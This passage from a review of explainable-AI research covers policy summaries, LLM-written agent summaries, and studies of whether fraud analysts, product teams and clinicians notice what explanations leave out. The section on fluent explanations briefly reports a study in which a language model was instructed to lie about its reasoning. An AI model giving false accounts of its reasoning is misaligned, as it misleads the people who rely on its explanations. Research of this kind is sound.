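HIGHLIGHTS makes no assumption about how the viewer reasons. *Machine teaching* starts with such an assumption and picks the examples from which that viewer would best work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the aim as

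choose T to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k.

T is a set of k examples, each pairing a state with the agent's action in it. M is the way a viewer is assumed to reason, π̂(T, M) is the policy such a viewer would infer from the examples, and π* is the agent's real policy. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for instance by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. The kitchen-game tips also targeted gaps in what people already knew, but they were meant to help people act rather than predict an agent.

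Lage and colleagues modelled two kinds of viewer. One, the *imitator*, expects the agent to do what it did in similar examples. For this viewer, the algorithm adds examples to the summary one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions.

A *goal-inferrer* is a viewer who works out what the agent is trying to achieve and then what it would do to achieve it. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The best examples for this viewer are those that rule out wrong goals. If the robot detours 4 metres around a wet floor but drives across one when the detour would be 10 metres, the viewer can infer that it treats a wet floor as at least as bad as 4 extra metres but no worse than 10. An example with a 3-metre detour would add nothing, because the 4-metre detour already implies it.

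Lage and colleagues gave simulated viewers examples chosen for the other way of reasoning, to see what happens when the assumption is wrong. They then tested 147 people recruited online on two tasks. In one, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a different reward or penalty. In the other, it switched two drugs on or off for simulated HIV patients, based on six biological measurements. People studied 24 examples for the grid or 12 for HIV, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

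| Viewer | Correct on the grid | Correct on HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated viewer, examples chosen for its way of reasoning | 78% to 100% | 67% to 78% |
| Simulated viewer, examples chosen for the other way | 11% to 22% | 33% |
| People, examples chosen for an imitator | 38% | 45% |
| People, examples chosen for a goal-inferrer | 37% | 33% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

The simulated viewers did far worse with mismatched examples than with matched ones. For HIV treatment, though, the nine test states make the gap look larger than it is over all unseen states. Over all those states, simulated viewers were right 44% or 76% of the time with mismatched examples, compared with 89% or 91% with matched ones.

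Among the people who predicted HIV treatment, 78% described looking for similar examples, and only one described reasoning from a goal. Examples chosen for an imitator helped them significantly more. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no significant difference in the grid task, even among people who inferred a goal.

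On the grid, people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Inferring goals may work better there, but more careful participants may also have been more likely to work out the goal. There were only 20 people in one group and 11 in the other. Some participants relied on things the agent ignored. One thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only the colours mattered.

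If people reason differently about different tasks, nobody can choose the right model of a viewer from theory alone. Lage and colleagues recommend involving people in choosing the examples. At the hospital, analysts could ask a few managers to predict the robot's actions and then add examples where the predictions were wrong.

Machine teaching leaves out decisions that the modelled viewer would predict correctly without seeing them. If the algorithm assumes that viewers expect the robot to take the shortest route, it will leave out the ward shortcut. A director who expects robots to stay out of wards would then get the most common decision wrong. The version for imitators also counts every wrong prediction equally, so it is unlikely to include a rare emergency, which HIGHLIGHTS would show first.

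### Summaries written by a language model

Clips and examples leave viewers to find the patterns themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, have a language model describe the patterns in words. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent through 50 episodes, each a complete attempt at its task.
2. Use fixed rules to turn everything the agent observes and does into sentences.
3. Give this log and the running reward to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo in their tests, and ask for recurring behaviour, inconsistencies and performance figures in plain language.
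4. Generate ten summaries, represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers, and take the average. Keep the summary that ranks fifth in closeness to that average, because the closest ones tend to be generic and the furthest ones too specific.

Admoni and colleagues applied the method to seven agents in five small grid worlds. To check the generated summaries for six of the agents, they asked six graduate students who research reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the generated points, with partial matches counting as half. Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented claims were minimal, which seems generous given that the students disputed or only partly accepted enough points to leave agreement at 82%. The students also saw only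 a short video of each agent, so their agreement doesn't establish that a point was true of the policy.

All the students who reviewed one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls". The sample summary that Admoni and colleagues provide for an agent that has to find a key and unlock a door contains other mistakes. It gives the number of episodes as 70, but 70 is the maximum number of steps in one episode. It also says the agent's range of sight is limited and recommends extending it, which is unnecessary because this agent could already see every tile in front of it.

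The same summary gives no failure rate and reports no evidence that the agent got stuck. The agent failed to unlock the door in 7% of 500 test episodes, so the log probably included three or four failures. A director who read only the summary would learn that the agent varied in efficiency, but not that it sometimes failed completely.

Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. Participants first watched two minutes of full episodes and then rated both kinds of summary. The text got higher ratings on every measure, and 75.5% of people thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

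The researchers also tested whether people could recognise an agent from its summary. Each participant received either text or video summaries and had to match each summary to one of three short recordings. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents, although people with text were significantly more confident for one of them. With about 96 people per format, the study could have missed an accuracy difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Everyone used a summary in the matching task, so the results don't show how well people would have done with full recordings alone.

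Participants liked the text partly because it seemed to explain *why* the agent acted as it did. One had noticed the agent turning at random corners and was pleased that the summary gave a reason. But the language model received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any motive in the text is a guess. It may make readers feel better informed even if it is wrong.

A written summary of this kind would probably mention that the robot cuts through the ward, because the model picks out recurring behaviour. It is more likely to leave out rare events. An event that happens in one episode out of 100 has a 61% chance of being absent from a log of 50 episodes, and if it appears once, the model may not treat it as a pattern. The summary is also limited to what the log describes. If the log records where the robot goes but not how close it passes to people, the director can't learn from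 any summary that it passes too close.

### Several agents that work together

If the hospital has several robots, the director may also need to know which robot does what, and in which order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which every agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The algorithm lists the tasks that each agent completed in one run, in order. It draws a box for every task, labels it with the agents that did it, and adds an arrow from each agent's task to that agent's next task. If arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, it removes any arrow from A to C as redundant.

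Suppose one robot fetches a key while another clears a corridor, and then they move a bed together. The diagram has arrows from the key and the corridor to the bed, but none between the key and the corridor, because those two tasks could happen in either order.

Boggess and colleagues compared this with a separate graph for each agent, where the agent's most likely sequence of tasks was highlighted. Separate graphs can mislead people about teamwork. Imagine two robots in a burning building:

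| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | puts out the fire | rescues the victim |
| 30% | rescues the victim | puts out the fire |
| 30% | rescues the victim | waits |

Robot 1 most often rescues the victim, and so does robot 2. Someone looking at the highlighted parts of the two graphs would expect both robots to rescue the victim while the fire burned, but this never happens.

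In the study, 20 people used both kinds of summary and answered six questions with each. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. People got an average of 4.25 answers right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference, and took about as long with both. But of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have been more used to the flowchart style of the separate graphs.

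The participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order, both derived from the diagrams, but not the diagrams themselves. The improvement could therefore come partly from the format. Many of the questions were also about teamwork, which the separate graphs don't show directly, so the result mainly confirms that people answer such questions better when the summary contains the relevant information.

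In a second study, 21 people received written answers to questions such as when two robots would complete a task. The new method used the word "may" to mark conditions whose order was uncertain. With these answers, people predicted the robots' behaviour more accurately than with answers built from separate graphs, and this time they also rated them higher on all seven measures. But the method's output isn't always short enough to read. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

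A diagram of a single run doesn't show how runs vary. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but in that test each diagram described only one run in 100. The study's participants saw the three most frequent plans and how often each occurred, which works well only when a few plans cover most runs. The diagrams in the largest test averaged 8 boxes, compared with 534 for the separate graphs, but this difference is less impressive because each diagram covered one run and the graphs covered all 100.

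The diagrams also omit everything the agents do between tasks. A robot that cuts through the ward on every delivery would have the same diagram as one that uses the service corridor, if both deliver the same medicines in the same order.

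## Experiments on whether people notice what a summary leaves out

The director's three-question tree has no question about blood thinners, although the knee model recommends exercises for everyone who takes them. The tree looks complete because every patient reaches a leaf with a clear recommendation. If she assumes that it includes everything the model uses, she will conclude that blood thinners make no difference. Knowing that the tree may omit such factors would let her ask the analysts about them before she approves the model.

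Researchers have rarely tested whether readers notice what a summary leaves out. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies and found only two that varied an explanation's fidelity. Most of the 21 studies measured people's trust in the model, and few measured their trust in the explanation.

### Faithful, random and missing explanations

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied a model's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations separately. They recruited 327 people online and kept the answers of 286. Each person judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict beside each. The three classifiers were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of test tweets. Some people saw the four words that most influenced each verdict highlighted, some saw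 four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting.

To check how faithful the highlighting was, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers gave the same classification as before 97% to 100% of the time with the influential words and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighting | Stated trust, out of 5 | Gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer that the classifier shared |
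|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 0% |
| 97% | random | 2.7 | 17% | 0% |
| 97% | none | 3.0 | 6% | 0% |
| 76% | faithful | 2.6 | 12% | 9% |
| 76% | random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| 76% | none | 2.6 | 11% | 5% |
| 3% | faithful | 1.9 | 7% | 11% |
| 3% | random | 2.0 | 7% | 10% |
| 3% | none | 2.0 | 9% | 4% |

The last two columns give changes as a share of the opportunities to make them. Stated trust depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy, and no kind of highlighting raised that trust. With the 76% classifier, random highlighting significantly lowered stated trust, but faithful highlighting didn't. People who saw random highlighting also corrected more of the mistakes they shared with that classifier.

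So people can notice a bad explanation when it is as odd as four random words, which might include "the" and leave out the insult. A tree that splits on sensible features like age and cartilage but omits blood thinners has no such obvious flaw. Papenmeier and colleagues call for tests of explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model.

They also conclude that a faithful explanation cannot mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. But their participants could judge the tweets themselves, and the worst classifier was almost always wrong. The director can't see which treatment would have worked better for a patient, and a model she reviews is more likely to be wrong about only a minority of patients.

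### Stated trust and trust shown in behaviour

With the 97% classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no highlighting, but they followed its mistakes most often when they saw faithful highlighting. This could mean that explanations make people more compliant without their realising it. The evidence is weak, because each person saw at most about one mistake by this classifier and a group had about 32 people, so 36% and 6% correspond to roughly 11 and 2 people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

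A later study at the University of Technology Sydney also found a difference between what people said and what they did. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people from their social networks to predict students' grades. Participants saw one student's data and grade, with a LIME or SHAP chart of how much each feature contributed, and then made predictions for new students. The researchers edited the charts by hand to either match or contradict the features' real importance. A third condition had no chart.

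Stated trust didn't differ significantly between participants who saw a faithful chart, a distorted chart or no chart. The researchers also measured behaviour, as the share of appropriate decisions. This share was significantly higher with a chart than without one, but didn't differ significantly between the faithful and distorted charts.

Despite this result, people may still be able to tell a true explanation from a false one. Participants also had the true ranking of the features, which may have made up for a distorted chart, and a study of 30 people would detect only large differences. The result does resemble that of the fake-review experiment, in which people shown randomly highlighted words made better decisions.

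The study also tested *robustness*, meaning that an explanation changes little when the input changes little. People made more appropriate decisions when the charts changed little after small edits to a student's data, but their stated trust didn't change significantly. A director who gets a very different tree after each model update might therefore make worse decisions without reporting any loss of trust.

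The two behavioural measures are nearly opposites. Papenmeier and colleagues measure trust by whether someone follows the classifier when it is wrong, and Wang and colleagues by whether someone decides well. A person who accepts every recommendation would score high on the first measure but could score low on the second. Neither measure can replace asking people directly about what the explanation omits.

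Expertise may not help people notice a false explanation. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) varied whether explanations were faithful to the model and whether they agreed with expert knowledge. Laypeople tended to put more trust in faithful explanations, while experts tended to put more trust in explanations that agreed with what they already knew. The analysis included only laypeople who had misclassified all four examples and experts who had classified all four correctly, so it compares two extremes. If the pattern holds for the director, she will trust a tree that agrees with her medical knowledge whether or not it is faithful to the model.

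### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also make mistakes when an explanation is completely faithful. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this on 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half read explanations of a decision tree that predicts disease risk, and the others read about a logistic regression. Both models were simple enough to explain without any error.

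Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart that ranks features by overall importance doesn't show whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk. In the table, the figures marked "about" are derived from the paper's regression estimates.

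| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Recognised what it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of features by overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree or a formula | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, and people did worse than that with three of the four explanations. People who were good at reading what an explanation showed were not significantly better at recognising what it left out. With the feature ranking and the model itself, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident than people who recognised its limits.

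Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but their data only partly support this. People recognised the limits of the feature ranking and the map less often than those of the smallest-change explanation, but not significantly less often than those of the model itself, even though they found the model much harder to read. Each person answered just one question of each type per explanation, so some of the differences may come from the particular questions asked. There is better evidence that people who read an explanation well still infer more from it than it shows, so a director could pass every test of reading the tree and still draw false conclusions from it.

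People may be especially likely to miss what a tree leaves out. Those who saw explanations of the regression had about 38% higher odds of recognising a limit than those who saw explanations of the tree, though the difference was only just significant. Many people assumed that the feature in a tree's first question was the most important, as Bell and colleagues' participants did. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that even a high-fidelity explanation, one that agrees closely with the model, can mislead people about it.

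Some people notice when an explanation is incomplete. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied how *sound* (correct) and how *complete* explanations of song recommendations were. According to the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. Complete but unsound explanations improved participants' understanding more, although participants trusted them less. Participants had to say why the system had recommended a song, and a missing reason may be easier to notice in that task than in a decision tree that gives an answer for every patient.

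### Explanations in fluent sentences

Explanations in ordinary language can also hide a system's limits. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people discover the limits of a system that answers questions about pictures. In one condition, the researchers removed the colour from the system's images. People who read explanations rated the system's limited abilities higher than people who read none did.

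In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated how well different texts helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated separately from the model's reasoning and the lowest to the reasoning text the model produced before answering, which 56.5% of responses called helpful. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

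Showing readers the reasoning text instead of a summary may not solve the problem. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, then checked the answers by measuring what happened when the text changed. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

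People sometimes notice unfaithful explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people trusted a language model's responses less when the researchers had told it to lie about its reasoning. As with the random highlighting, this may mean only that deliberately false explanations are easier to notice than plausible ones.

### A chatbot that points out an explanation's limits

If people rarely notice an explanation's limits on their own, someone could point them out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) began *Explanation Navigator* by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation didn't give enough information to answer a question, the participants often answered anyway. For example, all nine tried to work out which feature mattered most from curves that show only how the score changes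 as one feature varies.

The researchers then put three kinds of explanation on one screen, which together answered every question. People tended to stay with the explanation they liked best and to treat any apparent agreement with another as proof that they had read their preferred one correctly. They also often kept the misreading when a chatbot answered each question with a suitable explanation. The sample was small, but the results suggest that giving the director a tree, a segment list and a feature ranking together might not correct a wrong idea she got from the tree.

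An online experiment with 316 people then compared three forms of help. The first group had an explanation and a brief note on what it showed. The second could also ask a chatbot questions, and it pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer one, and why. The third had the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that did the same and then showed an explanation that could answer the question. Half of each group saw how much each feature contributed to an applicant's score, and the other half saw the curves.

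People in the chatbot groups asked at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people chose it.

| Explanation | Brief note | Chatbot gives limits | Chatbot gives limits and another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
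| Feature contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also improved people's answers to the four questions that could be answered from the explanation, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature contributions. This shows that people were not just answering "cannot tell" every time, which would have scored well on the other six questions.

Some of the improvement over the brief note may come from extra time and practice, since the chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the others about 10. The two chatbot groups took about the same time, so the comparison between them is fairer. People may have learned more from the full chatbot because they could see from a second explanation what the first one lacked.

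Ratings were a poor guide to how well people understood the explanation, just as deeper trees had raised trust without raising accuracy. People who had learned only the limits of the feature-contribution explanation understood it better than people who had the brief note, but rated it as less detailed. An analyst who asks directors to rate a summary might therefore drop the statement that keeps them from misreading it.

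### Which disclosures researchers have tested

An analyst could disclose a summary's limits by stating its scope, giving its fidelity score or listing the cases it gets wrong. Stating the scope has the best experimental support of the three, but the online experiment tested it only as a chatbot's reply to a question. No group received a written list of limits. Xuan and colleagues advise against presenting every limit at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter, but they did not test this.

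*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) tested written notes on the source, confidence and limitations of a system's answers. In their comments, 18 of 160 crowd workers wrote that the notes on limitations and confidence helped them understand the system's constraints, and three were unsure how to interpret the notes. Some of the listed sources didn't match the answers, but nobody mentioned it, so readers may not notice when a disclosure is wrong.

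Telling readers the fidelity score is so far only a recommendation. Papenmeier's and Wang's teams varied fidelity but didn't tell participants what it was. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends giving people enough context to judge how sound and complete an explanation is. In a related experiment, *Show or Suppress?* (2021) tested how showing the uncertainty about each feature's contribution affected trust, perceived helpfulness and decisions. That uncertainty comes from the input data, so it doesn't measure how often a surrogate disagrees with its model.

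Readers could also misread the score. A director might assume that the disagreements are spread evenly across patients, or mistake the score for a measure of accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) warns against the second mistake.

A list of exceptions would address the blood-thinner problem most directly, but none of these experiments tested one. The closest evidence is from the apartment-price experiment, where a warning that an apartment was unusual helped people resist the model's inflated prediction. That warning was about a particular apartment, not a gap in a summary. To test a list of exceptions, researchers could give some directors the tree alone and others the tree with a note that it misstates the model's recommendation for most patients on blood thinners. They could then ask both groups what the model recommends for such a patient, and for a patient with another condition that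 neither the tree nor the note mentions.

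## Studies of working analysts and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far gave volunteers unfamiliar tasks. A smaller body of evidence comes from fraud analysts, product teams and intensive-care clinicians working on cases from their own field. Much of this evidence concerns explanations of a single prediction or recommendation, so it is only indirectly relevant to whether the medical director should get a tree or a spreadsheet. Meta's system is closer to her situation because its summaries cover a whole treatment rule.

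### Fraud analysts with and without a model's score

An online retailer uses a random forest to score every payment for fraud risk. It automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores, and human analysts decide the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested what these analysts should see. Three analysts who already used the system reviewed past payments in three stages. They first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation.

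Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
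| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Jesus and colleagues conclude that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The evidence for the gain in speed is good, but the drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1. None of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the score alone.

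The three methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME's list shared 23.5% of its features with TreeInterpreter's. LIME used 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in almost 90% of its lists. The analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster, perhaps because a list that hardly changes from one payment to the next contains little information about each payment.

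### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments. They restored the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two placebo conditions, one in which the list contained random features and one in which it contained irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

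Their financial measure treats the two kinds of mistake differently. They assumed that a customer whose legitimate payment is declined abandons the purchase half the time, and that the retailer has a 10% chance of losing that customer's future business, worth three times the payment. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value. They put the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at three times its value. This gives

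share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments),

where the 4 stands for the payment itself plus the customer's future business.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 2.2% |
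| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 1.6% |

This time the score significantly improved accuracy but did not appreciably change revenue. The explanations improved neither, and those from SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per payment compared with the score alone.

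The fraud rate explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. If only 15% of payments in the 2021 study had been fraudulent, and analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. So the 2021 finding that analysts were most accurate with data alone depended on the sample's artificial fraud rate. The fraud rate doesn't explain why the score reduced accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Chance could explain it, since the 2021 study had only 200 payments in each of those conditions. The follow-up may also have differed because the analysts had gained experience by then and could escalate payments they were unsure about.

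The choice of measure mattered because, when fraud is rare, analysts can be accurate by approving most payments. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition of the follow-up, but would lose the retailer about 13% of its revenue if fraudulent and legitimate payments were of similar size. This is why LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. With LIME's lists, analysts declined fewer legitimate payments than with the score alone, but caught 39% of frauds instead of 49%.

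The score saved an average of 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from a drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. The average times include an assumed ten minutes for each escalated payment, so a retailer whose senior analysts needed only two minutes for each would save much less time.

With random features, analysts' accuracy and losses were about the same as with genuine explanations. Their ratings show that they noticed something was wrong, since they rated the quality of their information lower than when they had the data alone. With genuine explanations, they said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone, but their decisions did not measurably improve. The order of the conditions may have affected these comparisons, since SHAP came first and the placebos came last, by which time analysts may have learned to ignore the lists.

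Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped, but they could have missed a small benefit. They would have needed about 5,800 payments per condition, instead of 500, to reliably detect a 2-point change in accuracy. At a minute per payment, each condition would take the three analysts about four working days.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither. The experiment had no condition with predictions alone, which had proved important in the test of anchors, so the predictions may account for the whole improvement.

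In interviews afterwards, the fraud analysts asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also wanted the interface to use the explanation to direct them to the relevant data and save them time. A more faithful list of features would not meet either request.

### Segment charts at Meta

Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, interviewed six potential users while developing their system. The interviewees' jobs included software engineer, data scientist, project manager and marketer. All six preferred small trees and a bar chart of segments to raw text. Those with less experience of data analysis preferred the chart to the tree because it wasn't obvious to them how to read a tree.

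The chart shows each leaf of the tree as a bar labelled with the conditions that define its segment. Green bars stand for positive effects, red for negative ones and grey for effects that are not statistically significant. A reader can understand one bar without following any other branch, which makes the chart similar to the tables that worked well for business students. The interviews only gathered the opinions of six people. All six expected the summaries to improve their understanding and make them more confident in the black boxes, but nobody tested whether they understood the models better or approved the right ones.

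One product team used the system in much the same way as the medical director would. It had a black box that chose among three ways for people to log in after clicking a notification:

- a traditional login screen;
- a one-click login with a code sent by email or text message;
- a screen where people could choose between the one-click login and another way to identify themselves.

Before launching the black box, the team reviewed a summary of it. People who had a recent password failure or were on a device they didn't own responded best to the screen with a choice. Active app users responded best to the one-click login, while people who mainly used the website preferred the traditional screen. The team also found from the summary that a mistake in the experiment's set-up had caused the system to record one feature's values incorrectly. They fixed it and launched the model.

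This mistake was in the data behind the model, so measuring the summary's fidelity could not have exposed it. Someone who knows the product has to notice that a segment makes no sense. The physicians who questioned the diabetes tree found a different kind of flaw in the same way.

But this is one success, described by the people who built the system. Wu and colleagues don't say how the team noticed the mistake, or how often teams felt reassured by a summary when the model had a fault they hadn't found. No other team reviewed the same model without the summary, and a simple table of each feature's values might have exposed the error just as well.

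Meta has also launched small rules in place of black boxes. In one case, a team tested two page layouts that showed more media. The first raised the target metric for some groups without affecting another metric that the team wanted to protect. The second raised the target metric more but harmed the protected metric too much. The small rules gave the second layout to people who had often viewed such media and the first to people who seldom had. After an online test, the team launched one of the rules, which achieved more than 80% of the organisation's goal for the target metric without harming the protected one.

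The 80% is a share of the organisation's own target, not of a black box's benefit, and Wu and colleagues report no black-box result for this case. Before the launch, with the old layout set at 100, they estimated the target metric at 100.9 and 100.8 for the two candidate rules and 100.8 for giving everyone the second layout. Each estimate had an uncertainty of 0.7, which was too large to separate the options.

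Experience with these systems also shows how much maintenance a model needs, which experiments with volunteers don't measure. According to Wu and colleagues, black boxes take a lot of resources and maintenance, but engineers can keep retraining them as the user base changes. A small rule is easy to write and maintain and can suit an app that has to start quickly, but it may perform worse over time unless someone refits it. Wu and colleagues give no figures for resources or maintenance, so another organisation can't use their account to work out which option would need less of either.

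### Intensive-care clinicians and sepsis advice

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about which to give and how much. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a treatment policy, the AI Clinician, on hospital records. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements. It then recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses has the highest estimated chance of survival.

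In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt this policy from the records of 18,143 patients and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician chose treatments for four past patients while thinking aloud on a video call. The researchers picked moments when the policy's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

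Clinicians had no advice for their first patient and a recommendation in words for their second. The recommendation for the third patient came with a chart of the five features that had most influenced the patient's grouping, and the one for the fourth came with a bar chart of five possible treatments. The bars showed the policy's score for each treatment and how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

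Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with words alone. But their decisions hardly changed. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every form of advice and 33% of the time without any. That is roughly 10 and 8 decisions out of 24, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Clinicians also rated cases as harder with the bar chart than with no advice. They all saw the formats in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to these differences.

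Seven clinicians never let the advice affect a decision. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call *negotiating*. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait to see whether fluids worked before starting the drug. Seniority did not appear to explain these differences.

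Clinicians gave several reasons for rejecting advice:

- It departed from the guidelines. Eight clinicians expected the policy to follow the standard sequence for low blood pressure, which is fluids first and then vasopressors if the pressure stays low.
- The doses seemed absurd. The policy's middle level of fluid was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The researchers had set the levels by how common each amount was in the records, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid.
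- Four hours was too long to commit to a risky treatment. Clinicians wanted to check within an hour or two whether it was working.
- The explanation made no sense to them. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice.

The last problem arose partly because the chart showed why the policy had put a patient in a particular group, but not why it selected one treatment over others for that group. A clinician looking for a medical reason for the treatment would not find it there.

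Clinicians most often wanted more information about the patient. Eleven said they would next do a bedside check, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. They considered such checks more reliable than anything in the policy's data. Several valued the comparison of outcomes under different treatments, and one called it the most convincing reason to change a decision. Some found it reassuring to see what other clinicians had done, while others worried that novices would copy common mistakes.

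Several also said their trust would depend on evidence they had read before using the system, such as a randomised trial in a respected journal. A treatment summary could partly meet these requests by giving the estimated effect of each option and the source of the estimate, either a trial or past records.

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024) describes a system for diagnosing sepsis that shows how uncertain its prediction is and suggests which laboratory tests would reduce the uncertainty. Six clinicians evaluated a prototype. The paper calls the approach promising, but six clinicians are too few to establish that it improves diagnoses.

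### Whether the rejected advice was any good

Counting how often clinicians accept advice doesn't show whether they should have accepted it. Nobody knows which treatment was best for the patients in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, and there are reasons to doubt the policy.

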